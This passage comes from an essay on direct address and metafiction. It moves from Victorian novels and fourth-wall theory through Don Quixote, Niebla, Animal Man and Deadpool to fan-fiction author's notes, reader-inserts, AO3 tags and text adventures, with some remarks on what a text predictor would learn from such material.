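| 1780–1850 | 99 | 13.6% | about 13 |
| 1850–1920 | 52.5 | 6% | about 3 |

The word "reader" became less than half as common over the two centuries, and fiction followed this trend. Direct calls to the reader peaked in the middle period, but *Jane Eyre* accounts for about a fifth of that period's total, with 31 calls, or about one every 6,000 words. Because 56% of direct calls have no adjective, "dear reader" is less typical than its fame suggests.

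Kirilloff wrote a program to search 2,000 novels from 1800 to 1923. It removed dialogue and then looked for sentences with words such as "reader", "you" and "this story". It found address in 1,864 of the novels, with an average of 49 instances per novel, and the average stayed steady over time. These results seem at first to contradict Claridge's.

The two results are compatible because Claridge counted only the word "reader". Kirilloff found that novelists increasingly replaced "reader" with "you", so the noun could become less common even if novelists addressed readers as often as before. This fits Claridge's observation that English prose in general became more conversational.

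Kirilloff's total is probably less exact than Claridge's. The program recognised dialogue by its quotation marks, with adjustments for missing and nested ones. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (2026) explains that this is risky because writers sometimes leave speech and thought unmarked, or put quotation marks around words they mean ironically. If a character thinks "you fool" without quotation marks, a program could mistake it for a remark to the reader. The "you" in *The Jungle* is another problem, since it is debatable whether Sinclair is addressing anyone.

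Kirilloff presents the steady rate as evidence against the critic Garrett Stewart, who wrote that modernism "outlawed" reader address and drove it underground. The collection ends in 1923, before many of the major modernist novels came out, so it can't be used to test much of that claim. Kirilloff has since used a database of 60,000 instances of reader address to study authors from the Victorian era to the present.

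### What old books would teach a predictor

In the United States in 2026, copyright has expired on every book published before 1931, so a public-domain collection can include nearly any Victorian novel but only a small part of the fiction published since.

The collection would not represent all older periods equally. *Tristram Shandy* and *Tom Jones* come from the period with the highest rate of the word "reader" in Claridge's table, but *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013) notes that HathiTrust, a huge library of scanned books, holds relatively little eighteenth-century fiction. Among later books, Calvino's are still in copyright, as are most of the novels behind Werner Wolf's thesis, cited by Neumann and Nünning, that self-reference has been increasing since the 1950s. A model can still learn from these books through pirated copies or reviews that quote them.

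A model should therefore learn mainly the friendly, trust-building kind of address from public-domain fiction, and associate it with prose that looks old. Useful cues would include dated spelling, references to "the last chapter" and a narrator who says "I" or "we". In the fiction Claridge studied, 41.8% of the uses of "reader" share a sentence with a first-person pronoun. A model that has learned these cues should give "the reader" a much higher probability in a pastiche of Thackeray than in a present-day thriller, where an occasional "you" would be more likely.

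Even in the pastiche, the probability of addressing the reader at any given point should be low. Brontë addressed the reader of *Jane Eyre* far more often than most novelists did, but still only about once in 6,000 words, so a model that wrote "dear reader" on every page would be doing it too often.

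## How do characters in novels, plays and comics come to know that they are fictional?

Some characters know from the start that they are fictional and mention it in passing. Others find out during the plot, perhaps from a printed book about themselves or from the author in person. The passing remarks are surprisingly hard to interpret, even though they look simpler than the discoveries.

### What the remark means

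Early in the film *On Her Majesty's Secret Service* (1969), a woman runs away from James Bond and leaves him on a beach holding her slippers. "This never happened to the other fellow," he says, and smiles into the camera. George Lazenby was playing Bond for the first time, after Sean Connery, so viewers take the other fellow to be Connery. But in the world of the film, Bond is a real spy whom no actor has ever played, so it is unclear how he could be talking about Connery.

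Semeijn approaches the problem by comparing Bond's line with more ordinary sentences about fiction. The table below adapts a grid from her paper.

| | About someone as a living person | About someone as an invented character |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere claim | "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo lives in the Shire." | "Tolkien invented Frodo." |
| Claim made as part of a story | "Frodo had a very trying time that afternoon." | "This never happened to the other fellow." |

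When Tolkien writes that Frodo had a trying afternoon, he only pretends to assert it, and philosophers call such a sentence fictional. A reader who says that Tolkien invented Frodo is making a sincere and true claim, which they call metafictional. Bond's line resembles both kinds, because it belongs to the story but treats Bond as a role that actors play.

If the line is purely fictional, Bond is referring to someone who doesn't exist in his world, and he is talking nonsense, like a stranger on a train who complains about the actor who used to play him. This explains why the line is odd, but not why viewers, who know that women did not run away from Connery's Bond, also recognise it as true.

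Now suppose that the line is purely metafictional. The story stops for a moment and a real person makes a real claim about the Bond films. Semeijn treats Lazenby as that person for simplicity, although the scriptwriters would be equally good candidates. This reading makes the line true, but it also means that Bond doesn't say it, and in the film Bond surely says something strange on the beach. The problem is clearer when other characters are present. In the animated film *Turtles Forever*, one of the turtles keeps talking to the audience until a villain grabs him and shouts that there is nobody there. The villain could hardly react to a remark that only the scriptwriter had made.

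Semeijn therefore combines the two readings. A statement breaks the fourth wall if it makes it true in the story that someone says something incoherent and if, in the real world, it is also a true statement about the story. On this account, the same words have both readings, and nobody crosses from one world to the other. Semeijn thinks the comedy comes from having to switch between the readings.

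In John Dickson Carr's novel *The Hollow Man*, Gideon Fell explains his lecture by saying, "Because we're in a detective story", and adds that he and his friends won't fool the reader by pretending otherwise. This explanation fits the definition. It is correct as a description of the novel, but it makes no sense in Fell's world, where he is an ordinary man giving a talk and there is no reader.

In the comic *Dead Presidents*, Deadpool remarks that he has about six pages to kill ten presidents and their henchmen, then suggests that the reader put on a song by the metal band Pantera. Unlike the remark about pages, the suggestion can't be true or false, so Semeijn offers a slightly broader version of the definition for such cases. It requires only that the words make sense as talk about the story in the real world.

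Even the broader version may be too strict about what counts as making sense. *Medium Awareness*, a page on the fan wiki TV Tropes, which catalogues storytelling devices, describes a fan fiction in which a boy called Tamaki addresses the audience and mentions how much time is left in "this episode". He believes he is in an anime, and another character eventually has to explain that they are in a fan fiction. Tamaki's belief is false of the work he appears in, so it doesn't meet the original definition, yet most readers would surely say that he breaks the fourth wall. The definition need only require that the remark be about the story as a story, whether or not the character gets the details right.

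Characters can also have such thoughts without saying them aloud. In John Barth's story "Lost in the Funhouse", a boy named Ambrose comes to believe that he is a fictional character. Satık's *The fourth wall against possibilism on truth-in-fiction* uses this example to argue against a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, Lewis held that something is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds where someone tells that story as known fact. In all those worlds Ambrose is a real boy, so his belief is false there. Satık objects that, according to the story, Ambrose is right. Semeijn's double reading handles this case better, because it allows the same thought to be false in Ambrose's world and true in ours.

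### Characters who are fictional inside the story too

Semeijn's definition leaves out some famous works, including Woody Allen's *The Purple Rose of Cairo*, where a man steps out of a film within the film. Luigi Pirandello's play *Six Characters in Search of an Author* has a similar structure. Six characters whose author has abandoned them turn up at a theatre and ask the company to stage their story. One of them, the Father, calls their abandonment "a real crime", in a translation quoted by The Millions' *King, God, Smart-Ass Author* (2019). He also points out that a character outlives the writer who made him.

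All of this is coherent inside the play. The Father really did have an author, and the company can understand his complaint even if they find it hard to believe. Semeijn therefore classes both works with stories about travel between worlds, one of which is a fiction.

She acknowledges that her view conflicts with ordinary usage. Many people online call these works fourth-wall breaks, and Satık gives Pirandello's play as a famous example. According to Satık, the play makes it true that the Mother, another of the six, is a fictional character.

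Rouille (2025), in *Varieties of metafictions*, raises a harder case. In Muriel Spark's novel *The Comforters* (1957), Caroline Rose discovers that she is the leading character of a novel. "Caroline Rose is a fictional character" is true both in the story and in the real world. Semeijn could reply that Caroline is in a novel inside Spark's novel, just as the man on the screen is in a film inside Allen's. That reply is less convincing here because Allen shows the audience two films, while readers of *The Comforters* have only one book about Caroline, and it's hard to say where the inner novel would stop and Spark's would start.

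In Rouille's own account, a metafiction turns part of the outside view of itself into fiction. This easily explains Caroline and the Father, but it explains less well why Bond's line is funny, so the two accounts are probably best used for different purposes.

Jokes fit Semeijn's definition and long plots tend not to, because a remark that makes no sense in a character's world can do little there except puzzle the people around him. For a character to discover that she is fictional, and then plead or rebel, it has to be true in her world that she is fictional. She also needs someone to plead with, so a writer who wants such a plot will usually have to put an author into the story, which makes the author partly fictional too.

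The stage allows an exception. Satık mentions a theatre version of *Peter Pan* in which Peter asks the audience to clap if they believe in fairies, because only loud clapping can save Tinker Bell. The real audience decides what happens next. Peter's request makes sense in his world because the fairy's life depends on the answer, and there is no fictional audience on stage to receive it.

The wider everyday sense of "breaking the fourth wall" is more useful than Semeijn's for describing training text, because a model learns the phrase from people who use it for both Pirandello and Deadpool. Stories in which characters discover that they live in a computer simulation are a separate kind, because they discover a machine rather than a text.

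### Reading a book about oneself

Part Two of *Don Quixote* came out in 1615, ten years after Part One, and its hero soon hears that someone has published his adventures. In the chapter *Of the laughable conversation that passed between Don Quixote, Sancho Panza* (Standard Ebooks edition), he can hardly believe it, because the blood of his enemies is not yet dry on his sword. He suspects that a sage published the adventures by magic, then worries about how the author has described his love for Dulcinea.

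A student, Samson Carrasco, confirms the news and says more than twelve thousand copies are in print. He also reports that some readers would have liked fewer beatings, and that others complain that the author forgot to say who stole the donkey belonging to Don Quixote's squire, Sancho Panza. Sancho, who has already found a mistake in Dulcinea's title, says he needs a drink and goes home.

Neither man concludes that someone made him up. Both take the book for a history, and Don Quixote says that historians who lie deserve to be burned like counterfeiters. His remarks make sense within his own world, so by Semeijn's definition he never breaks the fourth wall. The scene is still metafiction, because Cervantes uses it to discuss his own earlier volume.

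In 1614 a writer using the name Avellaneda published an unauthorised sequel to Part One of *Don Quixote*, and Cervantes worked it into the plot of Part Two. In *The History of Don Quixote, Volume 2, Part 35* (Project Gutenberg, 2004), two gentlemen at an inn have a copy. They tell Don Quixote, who is on his way to Saragossa, that the sequel's hero took part in a tournament there. He decides never to set foot in the city, so that everyone will see that the other Don Quixote is an impostor. Sancho agrees that the men in that book must be different people, because the other Sancho is a glutton and a drunkard.

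Don Quixote changes the plot to contradict a rival author's book about him. He keeps up the quarrel until his death, though more politely. In the will he makes on his deathbed, he apologises to the rival author for having given him the occasion to write such nonsense.

### Meeting the author

Augusto Pérez, the hero of Miguel de Unamuno's novel *Niebla* ("Mist"), has been unlucky in love and is thinking of killing himself. He has read an essay on suicide by a writer called Unamuno, so he goes to Salamanca to consult him. Unamuno tells him that he can't kill himself because he isn't alive and exists only in Unamuno's imagination.

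Augusto argues back, suggesting that perhaps Unamuno is the one who doesn't really exist and is only an excuse for Augusto's story to reach the world. When Unamuno gets annoyed and decides that Augusto must die, Augusto finds that he very much wants to live. He begs, and when begging fails he warns that Unamuno will die too, along with everyone who reads the book. Then he goes home, eats an enormous supper and dies. A doctor examines the body and declares that heart, stomach and head are all one thing, and that Augusto died of all three. Llácer Llorca's *Catarsis creativa del ser* opens with the doctor's line.

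Readers learn that Augusto is fictional well before he does. Gobyn's *Textual Effects of Metalepsis* quotes an earlier passage in which the author interrupts a conversation between Augusto and his friend Víctor Goti to announce that he is the God of these two poor devils. A preface normally belongs to the real world, but the 1914 edition of Unamuno's *Niebla* opens with a prologue signed by Víctor, who explains that Unamuno insisted he write it and mentions Augusto's "mysterious" death.

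In Flann O'Brien's *At Swim-Two-Birds* (1939), the characters already know that they work for a novelist called Dermot Trellis. They live with him in a hotel, resent what he makes them do, and drug him so that they can live as they please while he sleeps. Trellis has also assaulted Sheila Lamont, a character he invented. Their son has a gift for writing, and the rebels get him to write a story in which Trellis suffers horribly and stands trial. Then a maid burns the pages of Trellis's manuscript that keep the rebels in existence, and they disappear. Trellis is himself a character in a book by an unnamed student, so the characters are rebelling against a fictional author rather than O'Brien.

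Some authors stop their characters before they get that far. Howard Schoenfeld's short story "Built Up Logically", which Gobyn also discusses, ends with the narrator typing out the death of a character called Frank as a warning to other rebellious characters.

The cartoon *Duck Amuck* (1953), directed by Chuck Jones, tells a story of this kind in about seven minutes. Daffy Duck is playing a musketeer when the scenery behind him runs out. He asks what is going on, and the scenery changes to a farm, then a beach in Hawaii. A brush paints him in the wrong colours, his guitar makes the wrong noises and an eraser rubs him out. Daffy keeps protesting and finally demands to see whoever is responsible. The camera pulls back to show Bugs Bunny at the drawing board. The audience gets an answer, but Bugs is also a fictional character, and Jones never appears.

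Grant Morrison's DC comic *Animal Man* (1988–1990) uses similar material to tell a much sadder story. Its main character, Buddy Baker, is a minor superhero with a wife and two children. Sam Scott (2020), in *Year of the Month*, describes how the evidence builds up. In an early issue, a huge paintbrush reaches in from outside the picture. Later, the physicist James Highwater appears in Buddy's house and starts to turn into a pencil sketch. The two men take peyote in the Arizona desert, where Buddy meets an earlier version of himself, whom DC had erased when it rewrote the history of its fictional universe in 1985. He also turns towards the reader and realises someone is watching.

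Buddy comes home to find his family murdered. He takes revenge, which doesn't help, and then tries to go back in time. According to DC Comics News' *Retro-Review*, the time machine leaves him almost invisible and unable to change anything, and he eventually accepts his loss. He meets Morrison only after this, when Morrison is about to hand the comic over to another writer. Their talk seems to achieve nothing, but when Buddy gets home his family is alive, because Morrison has brought them back as a parting gift.

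Morrison describes entering a story this way as wearing a "fiction suit". Keith Scott, in *No Guru, No Method, No Teacher*, quotes a comparison with the suit an astronaut puts on to go into space. The image fits all these authors. The Unamuno who receives Augusto has the real man's name and opinions, but he can only talk to Augusto by becoming a character in the same book.

### Noticing the medium

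A character can also work out the truth without an author's help. In John Scalzi's novel *Redshirts* (2012), new crew members on a starship notice that junior staff keep dying on missions while the senior officers survive almost anything. The title refers to the minor crewmen in red shirts who often die in *Star Trek*. A colleague who has collected figures on the deaths concludes that a badly written television show from the past is controlling their lives. The crew members travel back in time to the studio and save the producer's son, and in return he agrees to stop killing characters like them just for effect.

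The crew in John Scalzi's novel *Redshirts* believe that they are characters in a television show. They are right that they are fictional, but the show exists only inside the novel. Scalzi makes a joke of this at the end of the main story, when the narrator destroys the ship with everyone on board, then says he was kidding and that they all lived happily ever after.

In the *Lord of the Rings* parody *Bored of the Rings*, Bromosel hears that he will die around page eighty-eight. In the line Gobyn quotes, he "looked up to the top of the page and winced". Gobyn distinguishes this kind of joke from the revolt against Trellis because the page number belongs to the book in the reader's hands, not just to a story inside it. She argues that references to the actual book usually break readers' illusion, while crossings inside the story tend to draw readers in further. Her claim is plausible, but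 she bases it on interpreting novels, not on asking readers.

Marvel's Deadpool knows he is fictional without needing any evidence. In the films he makes fun of the budget and of the actor who plays him. She-Hulk talked to her readers before Deadpool was created, in a comic that John Byrne started in 1989. In the television series *She-Hulk: Attorney at Law* (2022), the lawyer Jen Walters starts talking to the camera after she gets her powers. According to TV Tropes' *Fourth-Wall Observer*, she and the Hulk both seem confused the first time she does it. In the last episode she dislikes the ending so much that she climbs out through the streaming service's menu, finds the writers' room and gets the machine in charge of the plots to change it.

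According to TV Tropes, when a character knows that they are fictional and their friends don't, the friends usually think the character is mad. Writers sometimes agree with the friends. In the sitcom *Community*, Abed talks as though his life were a television show, but the series eventually presents this as his way of coping with a world he finds hard to understand.

| Work | What reveals the fiction | Who stands outside it | Response | Ending |
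|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don Quixote*, Part Two | A printed history of the hero, then a rival sequel | Two authors and their readers | Vanity, corrections, a change of route | He dies and apologises to the rival author |
| *Niebla* | The author tells him | Unamuno | Argument, plea, threat | He dies |
| *At Swim-Two-Birds* | The characters already know | Trellis, whom a student invented | Revolt | The rebels vanish with the manuscript |
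| *Duck Amuck* | Scenery, brush and eraser | Bugs Bunny | Protest | Bugs gloats |
| *Animal Man* | Pencil lines and a vision | Morrison and the readers | Grief, then a plea | Morrison restores his family |
| *Redshirts* | A pattern in the deaths | The makers of a television show | A bargain | The crew survive |
| *She-Hulk* (television) | Awareness comes with her powers | Viewers, then the show's makers | Jokes, then a complaint | She gets a new ending |
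| Deadpool comics and films | He simply knows | Readers and viewers | Jokes | The series continues |

The plots in the table have no typical ending, but few of the characters stay calm when they learn they are fictional. Those who joke about it tend to be in long-running series, which is understandable, since Marvel needs Deadpool to be able to carry on in the next issue. Even *Animal Man* returns its hero to roughly where he started, with his family alive for the next writer to use.

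Semeijn suggests that a character who addresses the audience often enough may stop breaking the fourth wall. People start to accept that he can see them, and they pretend to be the audience in his world. She hasn't tested this hypothesis on readers. If she is right, Deadpool's remarks to the reader are by now part of the story.

In most fiction, characters are only briefly aware that they are fictional. *Medium Awareness* describes this awareness as typically used for a joke or two, after which nobody mentions it again. Such moments are common in newspaper comic strips. Garfield, for example, gets hit by a shoe, reads the word "SPLUT!" above his head and objects that shoes don't go "splut".

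### Description and performance

A language model trained only on text can learn from all of *Don Quixote*, but only from what people have written about the cartoon *Duck Amuck*. A description of a fourth-wall break rarely breaks the fourth wall itself. For example, "Deadpool talks to the reader" is an ordinary third-person sentence, and its writer could be entirely serious.

Comics and films appear in text corpora mostly as summaries, wiki entries and reviews. Scripts, subtitles and fan transcripts include some dialogue, but a model is probably trained on far more descriptions of these works than scenes from them. No one seems to have measured the difference.

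Sam Scott writes that Morrison's *Animal Man* takes the implications of the fourth wall further than other comics do, and that they are "very disturbing indeed". The sentence ends in a colon that introduces a picture from the comic. A program that extracts only the text from the page will keep the colon and drop the picture. The next words are "It only gets worse from there", so a model trained on the text would learn that the scene is frightening but not what happens in it.

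Penguin Random House (2022) advertises a collected edition of the comic with the promise that Buddy "meets his maker: a writer named Grant Morrison". The DC Comics News review combines plot summary with praise for Morrison's planning. A model that read both could easily connect the name Animal Man with meeting an author, but would learn little about what the two should say to each other. Human readers can also encounter the story without its context, as Scott first did with Buddy's moment of realisation in an online article. Scott says that it was still terrifying.

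For novels, the original and its summaries can both be in the corpus. CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Part 2*, a study guide, covers Don Quixote's discovery in a few sentences, in which he "marvels and surmises that the author must be a powerful enchanter". This is accurate, but it omits the blood on the sword and the comedy of a man who has just become famous and wants to know what people are saying. The summary is in the present tense and has hardly any speech, while Cervantes tells the scene in the past tense and mostly through conversation. These differences help a predictor distinguish between continuing a story and continuing a study guide.

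Descriptions also make the device seem more common than it is. Fans write wiki entries about notable moments and don't list the pages on which Deadpool only fights. The TV Tropes claim that he is "constantly" breaking the fourth wall in his first film is a fair description of his style, but not a measurement. A page that collects hundreds of examples contains far more fourth-wall breaks per thousand words than any of the works it lists.

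Summaries can be wrong as well. The Millions' essay describes Don Quixote visiting a print shop that is producing "the very book you are reading", but in Cervantes's novel the printers are correcting the rival sequel. The mistake makes the scene seem more metafictional than it is.

Fans may give a character an awareness of being fictional that she doesn't have in the original. *Medium Awareness* reports that Pinkie Pie, a pony from the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, often knows in fan fiction that she is in a story. She comments on earlier chapters and answers the narrator. The entry adds that the series shows at least once that she doesn't know this.

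The same entry also switches from describing Pinkie Pie to speaking as her. The wiki's sober list of her habits breaks off mid-word, and she starts talking to everyone in capitals. She says this wiki is much more fun than the last one she visited, where people kept asking for citations. Then someone clears their throat, and the list continues.

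## How does fan fiction mix the author, the reader and the characters?

Fan fiction writers often talk to their readers on the same page as the story. They apologise for delays and thank people for comments before starting the chapter. Some also bring the characters into the introduction, or leave a blank in the story for the reader's name. Published novelists rarely address readers so casually, and their readers usually can't reply as quickly.

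In the invented examples below, Ruth, who missed the last train, is a character in a television series called *Last Train*, and its fans write stories about her.

### Author's notes

In a note before a chapter, the author might write, "A/N: Thanks for all the reviews! This is set after episode six. Enjoy!" "A/N" stands for "author's note". In a note after the chapter, the author might ask, "What did you think? Next part on Sunday, if my boss lets me."

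Herzog (2012), in *But this is my story*, started with about 2,000 stories on FanFiction.net, based on *Supernatural*, *Twilight* and *Star Wars*. Writers' notes usually came at the beginning of a story or chapter and often at the end, but very rarely inside the story. Herzog then studied 250 writers whose notes made claims about who has authority over a story. Some wrote about their own lives. Others explained what their story corrected in the original, thanked the people who had helped, or told readers how to interpret the characters. Herzog points out a double standard in telling readers how to interpret the characters, because these writers refused to take that kind of instruction from the original author.

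Herzog chose these 250 writers for their strong claims and set aside notes that only mentioned a sequel or a coming chapter, so the study can't show how common each kind of note is in fan fiction.

In an author's note, a fan writer addresses real readers, often to ask for reviews, and those readers may respond. A note that stays outside the chapter therefore crosses no narrative level, even if it openly discusses how the writer invented the plot. It differs from "Reader, I married him" in Jane Eyre, where a fictional narrator addresses a reader she can only imagine.

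An author's note inside a chapter interrupts the events: "The inspector took out his watch (A/N: remember this from chapter 2?) and frowned." The author briefly takes over from the narrator mid-sentence. Herzog mentions fans who complained that notes distract from reading, especially notes inside the story. This form is probably well known more because it annoys readers than because it is common.

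### Disclaimers and arguments with the characters

According to Herzog, fan fiction writers devised stock disclaimers such as "I don't own *Last Train*" to protect themselves against legal complaints, but later often made fun of them. One *Supernatural* fan admits to not owning the series, then adds, "I am working on kidnapping myself a pair of Winchesters." The joke treats the Winchesters, the show's two heroes, as real people whom a fan could kidnap.

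Other writers let a character deliver the disclaimer:

> "She doesn't own us," Ruth told the readers. "If she did, I would have caught the train."

This fits Semeijn's definition of breaking the fourth wall. The remark about ownership is true in the real world but makes no sense in Ruth's, where she is a passenger and nobody has the rights to her. Her awareness usually ends with the disclaimer. In the chapter that follows, she can run for the train as if she had never heard of the series. A page can therefore include both a character who knows she is fictional and a story without metafiction.

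Some notes go further and have the author argue with the characters:

> I told Ruth she would be spending another night in the waiting room. She has thrown a timetable at me and demands to see whoever wrote chapter one. (That was me, Ruth.)

Unamuno and Augusto have much the same argument in *Niebla*, but Augusto's life depends on it, whereas when Ruth loses, the chapter simply begins. Ruth also crosses a boundary between narrative levels when her timetable hits the author. Writers often set out these arguments like a play, with the speaker's name and a colon before each line. The arguments don't clearly fit any of Herzog's categories, and nobody seems to have counted how many notes contain one.

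### The author inside the story

In a self-insert story, the author enters the world of the source as a character:

> I knew this platform. I had watched the first episode eleven times, and in four minutes a woman called Ruth was going to miss her train.

Fans have long suspected authors of writing themselves into their stories in disguise. The usual accusation is that a character is a "Mary Sue", a term that *Beyond Mary Sue* (Busse, 2016) traces to a *Star Trek* parody Paula Smith wrote in 1973. Smith's Lieutenant Mary Sue impresses all the officers, saves everyone on a mission and is mourned by all when she dies.

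Sapuridis and Alberto (2022), in *Self-Insert Fanfiction as Digital Technology of the Self*, warn against treating "Mary Sue" and "self-insert" as synonyms. A Mary Sue may have nothing to do with her author, and people also use the label to dismiss female characters they dislike. A reader calling a character a Mary Sue is therefore weak evidence that the author is in the story.

A writer's own "self-insert" label is more reliable evidence that a character represents the author. Sapuridis and Alberto searched for such labels in *Harry Potter* fan fiction on four sites, looked through more than 100 stories and read a selection closely. On AO3, many self-inserts were about people who die in our world and are reborn in Harry Potter's. One narrator dies in a car crash and becomes the twin sister of Harry's friend Ginny Weasley. Another writer admits that the main character is a self-portrait,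 with a few details changed for privacy. On FanFiction.net, most of these writers entered the story to fix things they thought J. K. Rowling had got wrong.

These narrators know that everyone around them comes from a book, and often know what will happen next, but they consider themselves real. By Semeijn's strict definition, this doesn't break the fourth wall, because the narrator comes from a world where the books exist, which explains her knowledge. Such a story is about travel between worlds, like *The Purple Rose of Cairo*. It is still an ontological metalepsis, since someone from the readers' level has entered the story.

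### A blank for the reader's name

Reader-insert stories give that place to the reader:

> "You must be (Y/N)," the inspector says, and he holds out your ticket. You push your (h/c) hair out of your eyes.

Fan fiction that puts the reader in the plot may use blanks such as "Y/N" ("your name") and "h/c" ("hair colour"), which readers fill in in their heads. According to Fanlore's *Y/N*, "Y/N" seems to have appeared on Twitter in 2011, but stories that put the reader in the plot were already common on the website Quizilla in the mid-2000s. Related forms include the "xReader" story, which usually pairs the reader romantically with a character, and the "imagine", a short scenario that may have no plot, such as "Imagine meeting Ruth on the night train."

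Reader-inserts don't always use the second person. Sapuridis and Alberto found "you" in most of the AO3 stories they read, but the "Y/N" stories on the blogging site Tumblr were mainly in the third person, as in "Y/N waits outside". On the story site Wattpad, "I" was also common. The "Y/N" blank is therefore a better sign of a reader-insert than the pronoun.

Writers don't always leave "Y/N" blank. One "Y/N" has a gold right eye, a "soul-piercing blue" left eye, and hair that is half pink and half blue. Another has a famous grandfather and a place in a particular school house. Some stories give her a "face white as a sheet", which assumes a white reader. In one list of scenarios the writer slips from "your" to "my", apparently because she was imagining herself in the reader's place.

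"Y/N" can work much like an ordinary name. A note on one Wattpad story says the reader will follow "Harry and y/n" through their years at school. Specific details about the protagonist don't necessarily put people off, since another Wattpad reader-insert has 157 chapters and 23.5 million reads. But a fan quoted by Fanlore complains that either the protagonist does something the fan would never do, or the author avoids this problem by making her so bland that she just goes along with the plot.

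Calvino's "you" starts out as the person holding his novel and gradually becomes a character. In most reader-insert stories, "you" is a character from the start, and the text never mentions that anyone is reading. The only exception is the placeholder "(Y/N)", which is an instruction to someone outside the story to fill in their name.

Real readers can also influence the plot. Of the ten most prominent *Harry Potter* imagines that Sapuridis and Alberto found on Tumblr in March 2022, six answered requests or prompts from users. Writers who worked from anonymous requests were more careful to keep the reader's character neutral, presumably because they were writing for a stranger.

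### Characters who watch their own series or answer letters

Don Quixote only hears about the book of his adventures, but fans often make characters sit through the whole source:

> The inspector switched on the television. On the screen, a woman in Ruth's coat ran for a train. "I don't run like that," said Ruth.

In some fan fiction, the characters watch or read the story they come from. They may watch every episode in order, or read the novels aloud and stop to argue. The series exists in their world, so their comments on it make sense within the story. The appeal is that characters learn secrets early and see what the others did behind their backs. Some writers copy passages from the source, often in bold, and put the characters' reactions between them.

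In question-and-answer stories, readers send in questions and the characters reply in the next chapter:

> Trainfan92 wants to know why the inspector never smiles. The inspector read the card twice. "I smiled in 1987," he said.

If Trainfan92 is a real commenter, the story includes a real person's words. The inspector can answer them, whereas Jane Eyre could not answer her readers. The author still writes all the answers, but in role-play between writers, different people speak for different characters.

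FanFiction.net's guidelines forbid "interactive" entries, including second-person stories and Q&As, but Sapuridis and Alberto found plenty of second-person stories there.

### What AO3's tags can and can't count

AO3 writers can give a work tags of their own choosing, such as "Breaking the Fourth Wall", "Metafiction" or "Reader-Insert". There seem to be no published, dated counts for these three tags, so their shares of the archive can't be calculated. At the start of July 2026, 1% of the archive was about 179,000 works.

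Someone could work out older figures from two sources. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset* (trentmkelly) lists the tags of about 13 million public works, without the stories themselves. AO3 also once released a file showing roughly how many times each tag had been used.

Any total would depend on how AO3's volunteers organise the tags. They merge different wordings of the same idea and file narrower tags under broader ones. *Which AO3 tags are used the most*, a fan's analysis, gives 197,012 uses of "Alternate Universe" in 2014 but warns that writers didn't necessarily type those words. In June 2026, AO3 announced that a single discussion had produced more than 200 new standard tags, including many variants of "Reader-Insert" that now come under the main tag. A change like this can raise the total for "Reader-Insert" without anyone writing a new story.

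Counting tags also overstates how common these techniques are. One of the most popular works that Sapuridis and Alberto found under "Reader-Insert" had an original heroine and no blanks for the reader to fill in. The tag "Breaking the Fourth Wall" is ambiguous. Fanlore's *Breaking the Fourth Wall* records a second meaning in fan culture, where the wall separates fans from the people who make the series. Tag counts also give a novel-length work with one joke about its author the same weight as a story entirely about its author.

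Tags probably miss more cases than they catch. Writers have little reason to tag an ordinary author's note or a disclaimer spoken by Ruth. Many also word their tags in their own way. *What types of tags get created and canonicalized most on AO3* (Toastystats, 2015) found that only 3% of free-form tags were standard ones, although volunteers had linked some of the others to a standard tag as synonyms.

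Tags can serve as author's notes. Kennedy (2024), in *It's Not Your Tumblr*, describes how fans use them for commentary, a habit that became popular on Tumblr and spread to AO3. One self-insert in Sapuridis and Alberto's sample is tagged "EXTREMELY self-indulgent", which describes the author's mood more than the plot.

### One chapter page, line by line

The table below shows an invented AO3 chapter as plain text, including a reader's comment. The last column shows what marks each change of narrative level.

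| Line | Text | Speaker | Level | Mark of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes: | Website | Real world | |
| 2 | Sorry this is late, I had exams! | Author | Real world | |
| 3 | "She doesn't own *Last Train*," says Ruth, who has taken the keyboard. | Ruth | Real world, which Ruth has entered | |
| 4 | Work Text: | Website | Real world | |
| 5 | Ruth reached the platform as the doors closed. | Narrator | Events told | The label in line 4 |
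| 6 | "That was the last one," said the inspector. | Inspector | Events told | |
| 7 | (A/N: he's lying, see chapter 1!) | Author | Real world | Bracket and "A/N" |
| 8 | Ruth sat down on her suitcase. | Narrator | Events told | Closing bracket |
| 9 | You will have guessed, reader, that she had no money for a hotel. | Narrator | The telling | "You" and "reader" |
| 10 | She counted her coins twice. | Narrator | Events told | Return to "she" and the past tense |
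| 11 | Notes: | Website | Real world | The label itself |
| 12 | Should Ruth break a window? Tell me in the comments! | Author | Real world | |
| 13 | break it!! poor Ruth | A reader | Real world | |

The level changes six times in thirteen lines, and the speaker changes ten times. The oddest moment on the page is in line 3, where Ruth has joined the author in the real world. Counting level changes misses this because the level stays the same. A reader can notice it only from her name, and only if they know that she belongs in the story.

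All six marks are words or punctuation, so they can survive when a program converts the page to plain text. A plain-text copy of the AO3 page on which Toastystats posted the tag figures keeps the labels "Summary", "Notes" and "Work Text" and the text that follows them. It also keeps the label "Additional Tags" but loses the tags themselves. If the same happened to a reader-insert, the text would lose its clearest label but keep the apology about exams.

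Writers on FanFiction.net put their notes in the same file as the chapter, and there may be no "Work Text" label between the two. Unless the writer types a row of dashes or a line like "On with the story!", the only sign that the note has ended is a switch such as the one from "I had exams" to "Ruth reached the platform".

Conversion to plain text can do more damage to stories in which characters read their source. If only bold type separated the copied passages from the characters' reactions, the two run together, and a reader has to work out whether a sentence describes Ruth in the original story or Ruth reacting to it.

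Comments also depend on their context. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan argue in *Beyond Style* that fan fiction loses its meaning when researchers separate it from the site and community that produced it. That seems too strong for line 5, which anyone can follow, but it fits line 13, which makes little sense without the question in line 12.

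## How do games and interactive fiction address the player?

Games usually call the player "you". In a text adventure, "you" means both a character in the story and the person at the keyboard. Most text adventures don't use this difference, but a few base their plots on it. Some later games do something similar with save files and pop-up windows.

### A command, a parser and a reply

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, is a program that simulates a small world and describes it in words. The player types a command such as "open suitcase". Part of the program, the parser, compares this with the verbs and objects that the game's author has defined. If it finds a match, the program updates the world, prints the result and waits for the next command.

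In this invented example, the player's character is Ruth:

```
You are in the waiting room. The last train has gone.

> open suitcase
You open the suitcase and find a sandwich.

> eat sandwhich
I don't know the word "sandwhich".

> eat sandwich
You eat the sandwich and feel a little better.
```

The "you" who eats the sandwich is both Ruth and the player who decided to eat it. The error message is addressed only to the player, since Ruth isn't the one typing.

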